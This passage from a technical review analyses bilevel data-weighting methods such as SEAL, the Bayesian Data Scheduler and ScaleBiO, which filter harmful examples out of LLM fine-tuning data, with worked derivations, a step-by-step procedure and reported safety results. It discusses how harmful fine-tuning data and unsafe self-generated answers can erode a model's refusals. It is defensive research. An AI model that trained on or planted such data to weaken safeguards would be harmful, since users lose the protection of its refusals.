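The method lowers the weight of examples with a large positive gap and raises the weight of examples with a negative gap. Both copies train on the fine-tuning examples, but only the joint model also has to fit the safety set. If an example is compatible with the safety set, the joint model can fit it about as well as the reference copy, so the gap is small. If the two conflict, the joint model fits the example less well, which makes the gap larger. A negative gap means the safety data makes the example easier to learn.

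In the one-parameter example, suppose both copies start at the safe value $\theta=1$, with $w=0.5$, $\gamma=0.06$ and a learning rate of 0.1. After one step on the full data, the joint model is at 0.994 and the reference copy is at 0.9. The benign gap is −0.005 and the harmful gap is 0.183, whatever the value of $c$. At convergence, the joint model is at $1-\gamma=0.94$ and the reference copy is at 0, so the benign gap is −0.50 and the harmful gap is 1.38.

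Raising $w$ also lowers the harmful example's weight, so the derivative with respect to $w$ is $\gamma$ times the difference between the two gaps, or $-2\gamma(1-\gamma)$. The objective multiplies the safety loss by $1-\gamma$, so dividing by that factor makes the derivative comparable with the true hypergradient of −2. The result, $-2\gamma$, has the right sign at every $\gamma$ above zero. It is −0.12 at $\gamma=0.06$ and −1.98 at $\gamma=0.99$.

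### Dropping the reference copy

Shen and colleagues also give a version without the reference copy, called Algorithm 2. They argue that a large model can fit every fine-tuning example almost perfectly, so the lowest weighted loss is close to zero for any weights, and so is its derivative. Algorithm 2 therefore omits step 3, and its step 4 uses the example's loss under the joint model instead of the gap. SEAL's experiments use this version by default to save computation.

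The assumption is more plausible for full fine-tuning than for the LoRA runs in the SEAL paper. On Llama-3-8B, Shen and colleagues train 6.9 million parameters on 112,000 examples, or about 62 parameters per example, which is fewer than the tokens in a typical paragraph-long answer.

LoRA also lets the reference copy take little memory, because both copies can share the frozen model. A second set of 6.9 million parameters, with Adam's two running averages for each, takes up about 83 megabytes at four bytes per number. The reference copy mainly adds time, since each step needs three forward and backward passes instead of two, so dropping it saves perhaps a third of the computation.

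Xiao and colleagues use the same shortcut. They acknowledge that if a model cannot fit all the data, one may have to estimate the minimum of the fine-tuning loss by training further on it, then subtract that minimum from the objective. This would again require something like a reference copy.

In the one-parameter example, Algorithm 2 gives a derivative of $\gamma(c-2+2\gamma)$ with respect to $w$. If $c=0$, this equals Algorithm 1's result, because the reference copy has the same loss on both examples and the two losses cancel. If $c=3$ and $\gamma=0.06$, the derivative is +0.067, so the update lowers the benign example's weight. This happens because the benign example's answer is hard to predict, even though the example does not conflict with the safety set. The reference copy's loss would have shown this difficulty.

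The table shows how $\gamma$ affects the two algorithms.

| $\gamma$ | Joint model | Algorithm 1, divided by $1-\gamma$ | Algorithm 2 has the right sign if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.94 | −0.12 | $c<1.88$ |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 | $c<1.00$ |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −1.98 | $c<0.02$ |

A larger $\gamma$ makes Algorithm 1 more accurate, but it makes Algorithm 2 more likely to weight the benign example in the wrong direction. As $\gamma$ grows, the joint model's loss on the harmful example falls, so less unpredictability in the benign example is enough to outweigh that loss. Algorithm 2 works best when the joint model stays close to the safety set, which is the opposite of what the penalty method requires in theory.

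### What the published settings do

Shen and colleagues describe starting with a small $\gamma$, so that the model adapts to the safety data first, and then raising it to solve the inner problem more accurately. In their experiments, $\gamma$ starts at 0 and never rises far. The last column below assumes that $\gamma$ increases after each epoch.

| Model that learned the weights | Epochs | Rise in $\gamma$ per epoch | $\gamma$ in the last epoch |
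|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Phi-3-mini | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (benign data) | 3 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

During the first epoch, the joint model learns only from the safety set. At $\gamma=0$ the objective does not depend on the data weights, so a true gradient step would not change them. But the published update for the data weights has no factor of $\gamma$, so they change anyway. Xiao and colleagues keep the factor in their version, so the data weights would not change until $\gamma$ rises above zero.

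The softmax makes the fine-tuning data's share smaller still, because the average weight across 112,000 examples is 1/112,000. At $\gamma=0.06$, the update multiplies the safety gradient by 0.94 and an average fine-tuning example's gradient by 0.06/112,000, which is about 1.8 million times smaller. Shen and colleagues do not mention multiplying the weights by $N$ to bring their average back to 1. If their code follows the equations, the joint model learns practically nothing from the fine-tuning set. If the code rescales the weights, the fine-tuning set still has a coefficient of at most 0.06.

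Either way, the joint model is close to a model trained only on the safety set, and SEAL's score for an example is close to its loss under that model. SEAL draws each example about once per epoch, so on Llama-3-8B an example's selector value gets only about three direct updates. The first may come before the joint model has changed much. Shen and colleagues use the Adam optimizer throughout. If they use it for the selector too, it rescales each value's gradient separately, so the size of an example's loss may affect its selector value less than the equations imply.

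The examples that Shen and colleagues publish fit this reading. Of the three bottom-ranked ones from the Llama-3-8B run, one is an encouraging answer about training a dog to attack people. The other two are harmless: one correctly answers a question about an English village but addresses the user as "sweetie", and the other states that the European University Association is based in Brussels. The top-ranked answers largely repeat words from their prompts, which makes them easy to predict. Six examples are weak evidence, but a score based on conflict with safe behaviour should not rank harmless answers like the one about Brussels near the bottom.

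A much simpler procedure might therefore produce a similar ranking. A developer could fine-tune the model on the safety set, compute the loss of every fine-tuning example once, and drop those with the highest losses. Shen and colleagues compare SEAL with random selection, DSIR, standard fine-tuning and adding safety examples, but not with this procedure.

### The same update from Bayes' theorem

Hu and colleagues derive the loss gap in a different way for the Bayesian Data Scheduler. They treat the model's parameters $\theta$ and the selector values $w$ as unknown quantities and ask which values are probable given the two datasets. Bayes' theorem gives

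$$p(\theta,w\mid D_{\text{ft}},D_{\text{safe}})\ \propto\ p(D_{\text{safe}}\mid\theta)\cdot\frac{p(D_{\text{ft}}\mid\theta,w)}{p(D_{\text{ft}}\mid w)}\cdot p(\theta,w)$$

The left side is the posterior, the probability of $\theta$ and $w$ given the fine-tuning set $D_{\text{ft}}$ and the safety set $D_{\text{safe}}$. The last factor is the prior, the probability of $\theta$ and $w$ before seeing any data. The likelihood of each dataset is high when the model's loss on it is low, and each fine-tuning example's loss counts in proportion to its data weight.

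The denominator is the probability of the fine-tuning set averaged over all models. It depends on $w$, so it affects the weights. Hu and colleagues approximate the average by a single model $\hat\theta$, the one that best fits the weighted fine-tuning set. The negative logarithm of the posterior is then, up to a constant,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\theta;z_{\text{safe}}^j)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i(w)\big(\ell(\theta;z^i)-\ell(\hat\theta;z^i)\big)-\log p(\theta,w)$$

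Apart from the prior, this objective is the same as SEAL's with $\gamma$ fixed at $N/(N+M)$, because it uses sums where SEAL uses averages. With the default 1,000 examples in each set, $\gamma$ is 0.5. Hu and colleagues then set the loss under $\hat\theta$ to zero, which gives the update in Algorithm 2. In Bayesian terms, this treats the denominator as the same for all weights.

Their method finds values of $\theta$ and $w$ by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to ordinary gradient steps:

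$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{\eta}{2}\nabla_w\log p(\theta,w\mid D_{\text{ft}},D_{\text{safe}})+\sqrt{\eta}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution for each selector value. Because of this noise, the steps should eventually visit different solutions in proportion to their posterior probability, instead of heading for a single best one. Repeated samples could then show how uncertain each weight is, and an example whose weight varied widely between samples would be worth checking by hand. But the provider returns only the model from the last step, so no one can see how the weights varied.

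Hu and colleagues train for 2,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.005 for the selector values. If $\eta$ is that learning rate, the noise alone moves each value randomly, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2000\times0.005}$, or about 3.2, over the run. For an example with a softmax weight of 1/1,000 and a loss that stays 2 above the average, the loss would move the selector value by only about 0.01, so the weights would be almost entirely random.

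The learned weights were clearly not random in the experiments, since the plots show harmful examples consistently weighted below benign ones. The code must therefore differ from this reading of the equations, by adding less noise or by enlarging the gradient. One figure shows softmax weights multiplied by the size of the safety set, "for clarity". Doing the same during training would enlarge the movement from 0.01 to as much as 10. An adaptive optimizer such as Adam could also enlarge small gradients. The paper does not specify which of these happened, and its ablations do not include a run without noise.

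Hu and colleagues use a flat prior on the data weights in their main experiments, so it has no effect there. The Gaussian priors they tried weakened the defence. The prior on the model's parameters is equivalent to weight decay. So the two additions that distinguish the Bayesian version from SEAL's objective, noise and a prior on the data weights, have no demonstrated benefit for safety. The Bayesian version's larger coefficient on the fine-tuning loss matters more in practice, because the customer receives the jointly trained model and it has to learn the customer's task.

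### Comparing losses under a fixed pair of models

Comparing an example's loss under two models is an older idea. In 2022, Mindermann and colleagues used the loss gap between a trained model and a base model to find learnable examples and give them more weight during training. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mention this method in *ScaleBiO*, their paper on a first-order bilevel method for weighting whole datasets.

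A safety filter could use a fixed pair of models in a similar way. The developer would fine-tune a copy of the original model on the safety set, then rank examples by how much this training raised their loss. Subtracting the original model's loss would cancel the loss caused by unpredictable wording, as the reference copy does. In the one-parameter example, suppose the original model is at $\theta=0$ and safety training moves it to 1. The benign loss falls by 0.5 and the harmful loss rises by 1.5, whatever the value of $c$.

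But the original model has usually had safety training already. If it starts at $\theta=1$, further safety training does not change it, and both gaps are zero. Algorithm 1 avoids this problem because its reference copy trains on the fine-tuning set. If that set is harmful, the reference copy becomes less safe, and the two copies diverge on the examples that matter.

At the penalty strengths in the SEAL paper, the reference copy would cause a different problem. Suppose a maths example has a loss of 3.0 under the original model, training on the fine-tuning set lowers it to 1.0, and safety training leaves it unchanged. The reference copy learns the maths, but at $\gamma=0.06$ the joint model may have learned very little of it when the selector updates. The gap would then be close to 2.0 despite there being no conflict, while the fixed pair would give a gap of zero. Repairing SEAL's scores would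 therefore require both restoring the reference copy and training the joint model long enough on the fine-tuning data, with a larger $\gamma$.

### ScaleBiO and weights for whole datasets

ScaleBiO shows that the full method, with a reference copy and a strong penalty, can run on large models. Pan and colleagues learn one weight per data source, such as a public instruction dataset, instead of one per example. A softmax turns the learned values into sampling weights. The outer loss is the model's loss on a held-out reference set.

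ScaleBiO updates the joint model, the reference copy and the source weights together, much like Algorithm 1. It penalizes the inner shortfall with a multiplier of 100, which corresponds to $\gamma=0.99$ in SEAL's notation. SEAL's final $\gamma$ of 0.06 corresponds to a multiplier of 0.064. To save memory, ScaleBiO updates only a randomly chosen block of each model's parameters at a time. Pan and colleagues applied it to models of up to 34 billion parameters.

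ScaleBiO was first tested on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, in cases where the correct weights were known. In one test, one training source had 1,000 ordinary instruction examples, and another had 9,000 whose answers had been replaced with a full stop. ScaleBiO put almost all the weight on the clean source. In another test, the training data was half Chinese and half English, while 60% of the reference set was Chinese. ScaleBiO's weights came close to the 60:40 split.

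The larger experiments used 18 sources: nine high-quality sets produced mostly with GPT-4 and nine multilingual sets less relevant to the reference data. The table shows the three highest weights for each model.

| Model | Highest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | WildChat, 0.711 | Airoboros, 0.154 | ChatAlpaca, 0.119 |
| Llama-3-13B | WildChat, 0.711 | ShareGPT4, 0.137 | ChatAlpaca, 0.021 |
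| GPT-NeoX-20B | Airoboros, 0.986 | ShareGPT4, 0.005 | ChatAlpaca, 0.003 |
| Yi-34B | ShareGPT4, 0.627 | Airoboros, 0.111 | WildChat, 0.105 |

Pan and colleagues emphasize that the same four sources keep appearing, but the weights on them differ greatly between models. Airoboros gets almost all the weight for GPT-NeoX-20B and about a ninth for Yi-34B. Either the best mixture depends heavily on the model, or many mixtures do about equally well and the algorithm settles on one partly by chance. Repeated runs on the same model would help distinguish these explanations.

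Training Llama-3-8B on 10,000 examples sampled using the learned weights raised its score on MT-Bench, a test of 80 conversation questions graded by a language model, from 6.11 to 7.12. Its extraction score rose from 6.20 to 8.55, but its maths score only from 3.40 to 3.45. The same weights raised Llama-3-70B's overall score from 7.85 to 8.05. The comparison models were trained on a uniform sample of all 18 sources, plus the reference data. About half of that sample came from the multilingual sets, which a person could have removed by reading their descriptions. Pan and colleagues also had GPT-4 write the reference data to match MT-Bench's eight categories.

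Source weights are easier to learn than example weights because thousands of examples contribute to each source weight. They suit a developer combining several datasets, some of which may be unsafe as a whole. They do not help a provider who receives one upload with harmful examples scattered through it, because the whole upload would get a single weight. Pan and colleagues did not test a safety objective, and they warn that weights tuned to one loss may lead to a model that neglects safety.

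### What the convergence theorems cover

Shen and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that, under suitable conditions, a solution of the penalized problem also solves the bilevel problem. Pan and colleagues state such conditions for ScaleBiO. The most demanding condition is that the inner loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The inner problem then has exactly one solution, and the errors in the outer loss and its gradient shrink in proportion to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is now the penalty multiplier. The one-parameter example follows this rule, with a hypergradient error of $2/(1+\alpha)$, or about 0.02 at $\alpha=100$.

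The bound applies only if $\alpha$ is more than twice the ratio of the outer loss's largest curvature to the inner loss's smallest curvature. Both curvatures are 1 in the one-parameter example, so $\alpha$ must be greater than 2 and $\gamma$ greater than two-thirds. SEAL's settings would not meet this condition even in that example.

Pan and colleagues prove that if the step sizes and penalty are chosen to suit the length of the run, the average squared gradient of the outer loss falls at least as fast as $K^{-2/7}$ after $K$ steps. Halving the bound on the gradient's size therefore takes 128 times as many steps. Even where the gradient is small, so that small changes to the weights would make little difference, a completely different set of weights might be much better.

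Strong convexity is unrealistic for a language model, which has many directions in which its parameters can change without affecting the training loss. Xiao and colleagues therefore prove a result that does not need it, for a simplified Transformer with a single attention layer. Under their conditions, gradient descent brings the penalized objective $\mathcal L_\gamma$ below a chosen error $\epsilon$ within a finite number of steps,

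$$\frac{1}{\eta\mu}\log\frac{\mathcal L_\gamma(\omega^{k_0},\theta^{k_0})}{\epsilon}$$

rounded up and counted from a starting step $k_0$. Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\mu$ is a positive constant that depends on the model's state at $k_0$ and on $\epsilon$. Unlike Pan and colleagues' theorem, this one concerns the best possible solution and not just a point where the gradient is small.

Its conditions are still far from a real fine-tuning run. Some model must fit both the fine-tuning set and the trusted set perfectly, and the model's internal representations at step $k_0$ must be nondegenerate. The vocabulary must also have at least as many entries as there are response tokens in the two datasets combined. For SEAL's two sets of 112,000 examples each, with 100-token answers, that would be 22.4 million entries, while Llama-3's vocabulary has about 128,000.

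The theorem also does not specify the size of $\mu$. If the objective starts at 4 and the target is 0.01, the bound is about 6,000 steps when $\eta\mu=0.001$ and 6 million when $\eta\mu=0.000001$. In addition, $\epsilon$ has a lower limit that depends on the model's state at $k_0$, so the theorem does not guarantee an arbitrarily small error. The proof concerns updates computed on all the data at once, while the experiments use small random samples and models with many layers.

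For the Bayesian Data Scheduler, Hu and colleagues cite a theorem that Langevin sampling converges to the posterior. The theorem requires a step size that shrinks with the fourth power of the number of unknowns. For 10 million trained parameters, that is a factor of 10⁻²⁸, ignoring constants, whereas their learning rate for the model is 10⁻⁵.

More fundamentally, the theorem assumes that the posterior pulls the sampler back whenever it moves far from the origin. With a softmax and a flat prior, adding the same constant to every selector value leaves the posterior unchanged, so nothing pulls the sampler back in that direction, and the theorem does not apply to the version Hu and colleagues ran. A Gaussian prior would pull the selector values back, but that kind of prior made the defence much worse.

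## From learned weights to a fine-tuned model

Once an algorithm has learned the data weights, the developer still has to use them to produce a finished model. SEAL uses the weights to rank the examples, drops the lowest-ranked ones and fine-tunes again from the start. The Bayesian Data Scheduler skips the second run and keeps the model it trained while learning the weights. Xiao and colleagues keep the low-ranked questions but have the current model write new answers to them.

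### Ranking the data and training again

SEAL keeps the p% of examples with the highest weights and fine-tunes a fresh copy of a safety-trained model on them. Every kept example counts equally in the final run, so only the order of the weights matters. In their main experiments, Shen and colleagues kept 80%, or about 89,600 of RedOrca's 112,000 examples.

Because of the fresh start, nothing the model learned from harmful examples during selector training carries over. The method also produces an ordinary dataset, which people can read and any training program can use. A developer could select examples with a small open model, then upload them to a provider that fine-tunes a closed model.

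The main weakness is the cut-off. If a developer keeps the top 8,000 of 10,000 examples, the 8,000th gets full weight and the 8,001st gets none, even if their scores are almost equal. Hu and colleagues also object that nobody can set a sensible percentage without knowing what share of the data is harmful. If 1,000 examples are harmful and the ranking is perfect, this cut-off removes all of them, along with 1,000 benign ones. If 3,000 are harmful, even a perfect ranking leaves 1,000 of them in the kept data, or 12.5% of it. A cut-off on the weight is no easier to choose, because the weights can take any value over a wide range.

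### How much to keep

Shen and colleagues varied p while fine-tuning Merlinite-7B, a model derived from Mistral-7B. They measured safety as the average win rate on Anthropic HH and HEx-PHI. When they kept between 20% and 80% of the data, safety stayed close to its level before fine-tuning. Task performance fell as they kept less data, but even at 20% it was better than with standard fine-tuning on the full dataset.

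When Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, ranked the data, keeping 80% of it gave a task win rate 5.8 points above parity and a safety win rate 19.1 points above parity. Keeping only 20% reduced these margins to 3.3 and 14.2 points. Keeping less data therefore does not always make the model safer, and a random 20% of the data did about as well on safety as the 20% chosen by ranking.

The 80% setting suits RedOrca unusually well because ordinary SlimOrca instructions make up 80.4% of the dataset, so dropping 20% removes almost exactly as many examples as came from the red-teaming data. A developer with an unlabelled dataset would not know the proportion of ordinary instructions.

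The developer can roughly estimate the harmful ratio by reading a random sample. If 30 of 300 examples are harmful, the ratio is probably between 7% and 14%, so the developer should keep at most 86% of the data, and somewhat less to allow for ranking errors. Reading 300 examples takes five hours at a minute each. The reader will miss examples that look harmless but still weaken refusals, so it is worth fine-tuning at two or three values of p and comparing the models on tuning data.

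### Keeping the model from the weighting run

The Bayesian Data Scheduler needs no cut-off, because the provider returns the jointly trained model from the last step without further training.

Hu and colleagues argue that gradual weights tolerate mistakes better than a cut-off does. A benign example with a slightly high loss has less influence but still contributes to training. However, the selector's learning rate and the number of steps must still be set by hand. They determine how far the weights separate, so they serve part of the purpose that p serves in SEAL.

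Keeping the model also preserves any damage done before the data weights separated, and it leaves the provider without a filtered dataset to inspect or reuse.

SEAL could not skip its final run in the same way, because at the published penalty strengths its joint model probably learns too little from the fine-tuning data to be a good final model.

### Writing new answers to low-ranked questions

Offline bilevel selection gives each question-answer pair a single weight. If a sensible question about treating a burn has a dangerous answer in the fine-tuning set, the question loses weight along with the answer. Xiao and colleagues want to keep such questions, because dropping them makes the training data less varied.

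Every 500 steps, their algorithm has the current model write one or more answers, each up to 512 tokens long, to every question in a chosen set. Training uses these answers until the next refresh. For Llama-3-8B they used 56,000 examples, batches of 32 and three epochs, which comes to 5,250 steps and ten refreshes. If the set contains 10% of the questions and the model writes one answer to each, it writes 5,600 answers per refresh.

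A weight learned for the old answer doesn't suit the new one, because the two affect the trained model differently. Finding the right weights would mean solving the nested problems again after every refresh. One bilevel run on this model takes 11.75 hours, so ten refreshes would take almost five days.

Small updates to the existing weights would not keep up with the new answers either. In 500 steps the algorithm draws 16,000 examples from 56,000, so at most 29% of the new answers would get even one update before the next refresh replaced them.

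### A weight that needs no inner problem

Xiao and colleagues avoid learning answer weights by treating each answer as a separate objective. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the model's loss on answer $g$ to a question. As in their constrained version of the outer problem, the model must be weakly Pareto optimal, this time across the answers. If some model can fit all the answers perfectly, this only requires fitting one of them perfectly, so the model's smallest loss measures how far it is from meeting the condition:

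$$u(\theta)=\min_g L_g(\theta)$$

The algorithm adds a multiple of $u$ to the trusted-set loss, as in the penalty method. The minimum has a sharp corner wherever two answers tie for the lowest loss, so Xiao and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation, $-\log\sum_g\exp(-L_g(\theta))$. Differentiating this gives

$$\sum_g\lambda_g\nabla L_g(\theta),\qquad \lambda_g=\frac{\exp(-L_g(\theta))}{\sum_{g'}\exp(-L_{g'}(\theta))}$$

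The answers' weights are thus a softmax of their log-likelihoods. For example, losses of 20, 21 and 22 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Computing the weights takes one forward pass per answer and no separate training.

The trusted set does not appear in the formula, so it affects the weights only through the model, which trains on that set at the same time. Xiao and colleagues reason that answers with a low loss under this model are more likely to resemble the trusted data.

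Length can easily outweigh that resemblance, because the loss is summed over tokens. A 20-token answer with a loss of 0.5 per token has a total loss of 10, while a 200-token answer with a loss of 0.3 per token has a total of 60. The short answer therefore gets almost all the weight, even though the long one has a lower loss per token.

The algorithm multiplies each answer's loss not by $\lambda_g$ itself but by the ratio of the answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. This ratio is proportional to $\lambda_g$, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, only if the model that wrote the answers gave them all the same probability. Right after a refresh the two models are identical, so every ratio is 1, while the softmax weights can be as unequal as 0.67 and 0.09.

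This discrepancy can't explain their safety results, because those experiments used one answer per question, which makes the softmax weight always 1. The experiments therefore test whether new answers help, but not how well the formula weights multiple answers to the same question.

### Which questions to rewrite

By default, the algorithm picks the questions once and keeps them throughout. In their safety experiments, Xiao and colleagues also tried choosing the questions whose current data weights are in the bottom 10%. This "dynamic" version lowered the held-out loss on BlueOrca only from 0.83 to 0.82, but it makes better use of the new answers because they replace the answers with the lowest weights. In their experiments on data quality, rewriting 5% or 10% of the questions helped, but rewriting 20% made training unstable.

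The dynamic version has a possible flaw. The model assigns high probability to its own answers, so a question with a rewritten answer tends to gain weight and leave the bottom 10%. In the published algorithm, the question then gets its original answer back. A harmful answer could therefore return with a higher weight than before. The code may prevent this by replacing answers permanently, and developers should make sure their own version does.

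### If the new answer is unsafe

The published algorithm doesn't check new answers for safety, so if the current model answers a harmful question, that answer enters the training data. If all 5,600 rewritten questions were harmful and the model refused 70% of them, each refresh would add 1,680 unsafe answers. With five answers per question, 83% of the questions would get at least one unsafe answer.

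These answers are unlikely to get low weights, because a model usually assigns low loss to text it has just generated. An unsafe answer from the current model can therefore get more weight than the unsafe answer it replaced.

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and it refuses 70% of the time. For a small training step, each refusal in the data raises the log-odds of refusing in proportion to 0.3, and each compliant answer lowers them in proportion to 0.7. If 70% of the answers in the data are refusals, matching the model's own rate, the two effects cancel on average, since 0.7 × 0.3 equals 0.3 × 0.7.

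Xiao and colleagues sample new answers at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely answers more frequent, so training on them tends to strengthen whichever behaviour is already more common. If a model refuses 70% of the time, refusals make up 74% of the samples, and training makes refusal more common. Training makes refusal rarer in a model that refuses only 30% of the time, because 74% of its samples are compliant answers.

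The algorithm's only protection is the loss on the trusted set, which should keep the model refusing. This works better when the trusted set consists of refusals than when it is BlueOrca. A safer version would use a separate moderation model to check every new answer, and would either replace an answer that fails with a written refusal or drop the question.

### Running time and memory

Shen and colleagues timed SEAL on four A6000 GPUs. They used either Pythia-2.8B or Phi-3-mini to learn the ranking and then fine-tuned Merlinite-7B.

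| Model that ranked the data | Share kept | Selector training | Fine-tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Pythia-2.8B | 80% | 14 hours | 13 hours | 27 hours |
| Phi-3-mini | 80% | 20 hours | 13 hours | 33 hours |
| Pythia-2.8B | 20% | 14 hours | 3 hours | 17 hours |
| Phi-3-mini | 20% | 20 hours | 3 hours | 23 hours |

Selector training used 28.3 GB of memory per chip with Pythia-2.8B and 34.1 GB with Phi-3-mini, compared with about 28 GB for fine-tuning the much larger Merlinite-7B. This is probably because Shen and colleagues trained all the parameters of the two small models but used LoRA for Merlinite. Using LoRA for the small models as well should reduce memory use.

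A developer who fine-tunes on the same dataset repeatedly has to train the selector only once. Keeping 80% of the data saves three hours per run, so it takes five runs to recover the 14 hours spent training one selector and seven to recover the 20 hours spent on the other. Keeping 20% saves 13 hours per run, enough to recover either training time in two runs.

Xiao and colleagues report running times for their data-quality task on a server with an H100 chip.

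| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mixing | 0.24 hours | 10.53 hours |
| DSIR | 0.27 hours | 11.23 hours |
| Offline bilevel selection | 0.31 hours | 11.75 hours |
| LESS | 0.84 hours | 28.75 hours |
| One new answer for 10% of questions | 0.47 hours | 13.78 hours |
| Five new answers for 10% of questions | 0.86 hours | 30.46 hours |

On Llama-3-8B, offline bilevel selection took only 12% longer than direct mixing. Both methods process trusted data and fine-tuning data at every step, so most of the extra time goes to maintaining the weights. SEAL's overhead is much larger because it trains two models one after the other.

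Generating one new answer per question added about two hours to offline bilevel selection on Llama-3-8B, and generating five added almost 19 hours. Xiao and colleagues recommend generating one, because five improved the model only slightly.

The Bayesian Data Scheduler takes only slightly longer per epoch than ordinary fine-tuning and uses only slightly more memory. On one A100, Hu and colleagues measured 25.44 GB for the scheduler and 25.32 GB for ordinary fine-tuning. Booster used 57.86 GB on an H100 and took about three times as long.

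The difference in training time between the Bayesian Data Scheduler and ordinary fine-tuning is surprisingly small, given that the scheduler also trains on a safety batch at every step. If that batch were as large as the fine-tuning batch, the work would nearly double. Perhaps the ordinary run also included safety data, or the two kinds of example shared one batch. A provider should allow for the extra time to train on safety data until it has timed its own runs.

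### Reusing a ranking

SEAL's selector is a list with one number per example, so a developer can learn it with one model and use the resulting ranking to train another. Shen and colleagues did this in all their Merlinite-7B experiments. They argue that safe, high-quality examples help any model.

SEAL's ranking may also transfer because it reflects how predictable text is in general. Its scores are probably close to an example's loss under a safety-trained model, and language models tend to have high loss on the same text. If this explains the transfer, the ranking could miss examples that weaken refusals in one particular model.

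The experiments can't show how much quality is lost in the transfer, because Shen and colleagues never had Merlinite-7B rank its own data. The choice of small model made some difference. With Pythia-2.8B's ranking, the task win rate at 80% was 4.8 points above parity, a point lower than with Phi-3-mini's. At 20%, it was 4.7 points above parity, compared with 3.3 for Phi-3-mini's.

The small model also needs its own safety training. Pythia-2.8B had none, so Shen and colleagues first trained it on 112,000 examples from Anthropic HH. The 14 hours appear to exclude this step.

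A developer has to relearn the ranking after adding examples or rewriting answers, because each score belongs to a particular question and answer. A new safety set also requires a new ranking. After removing examples, the developer can usually keep the order of the rest. A selector network like the one in the Bayesian Data Scheduler can score new examples without retraining, but its scores need checking on each new kind of data.

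A developer who trains several models on one dataset can learn SEAL's ranking once and reuse it for all of them. A fine-tuning service, however, receives a new dataset from each customer and would have to learn a new ranking every time, so weighting the data during the customer's own training run is more practical.

### A procedure to follow

The steps below use SEAL's approach, because it leaves a dataset that people can inspect.

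1. Separate the safety set, tuning data and test data, and remove duplicates across them. Log the version of each dataset and an identifier for every example.
2. Read about 300 random fine-tuning examples to estimate the harmful ratio. Log the labels.
3. Train the selector from a safety-trained model. Shen and colleagues' Llama-3-8B settings are a reasonable start: rank-16 LoRA on the query and value matrices, batches of 64, three epochs, and learning rates of 0.00001 for the model and 0.005 for the selector. After each epoch, log the penalty strength, the average loss on both sets, and every example's loss and selector value.
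4. Repeat step 3 with another random seed and log how well the two rankings agree. Read examples from the top, the bottom and around the likely cut-off. If the bottom is full of harmless examples, change the safety set or restore the reference copy before continuing.
5. Fine-tune fresh copies on the top 20%, 50% and 80%, and on random subsets of the same sizes. Log the identifiers of the kept examples, the training time and the peak memory.
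6. Use the tuning data to choose p, comparing answers to harmful prompts, refusals of harmless prompts and task performance. If the model is still not safe enough, try adding safety examples equal to about 3% of the kept data, and log which ones.
7. If the model rewrites any answers, check each one with a moderation model before training on it. Log the old and new answers, the training step and the result of the check.
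8. Run the final tests once on the chosen model, and log the full answers as well as the scores.

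## Safety and task results reported by the methods' authors

To assess safety, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers, Hu and colleagues counted unsafe answers, and Xiao and colleagues measured the loss on trusted text. Counting unsafe answers gives the most direct evidence of safety, and the loss gives the least direct.

### Win rates for SEAL

In the main SEAL experiments, each selection method kept 80% of RedOrca, which combines 90,000 SlimOrca instructions with 22,000 red-teaming exchanges. The table shows win rates against standard fine-tuning on the whole set, so 50 means equal performance. "All data plus safety examples" means training on the whole set with extra safety examples equal to 2–3% of its size.

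| Model | Method | Anthropic HH | SlimOrca | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Random 80% | 50.78 | 50.80 | 56.31 |
| | DSIR | 57.57 | 55.84 | 53.95 |
| | All data plus safety examples | 57.97 | 54.22 | 64.49 |
| | SEAL | 60.22 | 53.88 | 69.29 |
| | SEAL plus safety examples | 67.19 | 53.91 | 77.28 |
| Merlinite-7B | Random 80% | 60.00 | 55.00 | 49.97 |
| | DSIR | 62.34 | 52.97 | 56.37 |
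| | All data plus safety examples | 64.38 | 53.59 | 62.85 |
| | SEAL | 76.72 | 55.78 | 61.50 |
| | SEAL plus safety examples | 76.41 | 53.75 | 64.87 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Random 80% | 54.22 | 41.25 | 55.51 |
| | DSIR | 50.62 | 44.36 | 50.38 |
| | All data plus safety examples | 47.03 | 44.51 | 52.75 |
| | SEAL | 62.19 | 49.53 | 54.51 |

Shen and colleagues summarize these results as gains of 8.5% on Llama-3 and 9.7% on Merlinite over random selection. Both figures are percentage points averaged over the two safety tests and SlimOrca, which measures task performance. On the safety tests alone, the average gain is 11.2 points for Llama-3 and 14.1 for Merlinite. On SlimOrca, the gain is 3.1 points for Llama-3 and 0.8 for Merlinite.

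The pattern is reversed on Pythia, where SEAL beat random selection by 8.3 points on SlimOrca but scored a point lower on the harmful prompts of HEx-PHI. Its overall average gain of 5.1 points therefore comes more from task performance than from safety.

DSIR used the same SlimOrca safety set as SEAL but compared only short word sequences. On Llama-3, it had the best SlimOrca score but did worse than random selection on HEx-PHI. SEAL did 15 points better than DSIR on HEx-PHI, so scoring examples by a model's loss seems to capture safety-relevant information that word counts do not.

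SEAL's advantage is much smaller over keeping all the data and adding a few safety examples. On HEx-PHI, SEAL was 4.8 points better than this method on Llama-3, 1.4 points worse on Merlinite and 1.8 points better on Pythia. With 330 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so all three differences could be due to chance. On Anthropic HH, SEAL's advantage was 2.3 points on Llama-3, but 12.3 on Merlinite and 15.2 on Pythia.

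On Llama-3, combining SEAL's data selection with added safety examples raised the HEx-PHI win rate by 8 points over SEAL alone and left the SlimOrca win rate unchanged. On Merlinite, this raised the HEx-PHI win rate by 3.4 points and lowered the SlimOrca win rate by 2. Shen and colleagues did not include the combination for Pythia because adding safety examples had not helped that model.

### How much the win rates vary by chance

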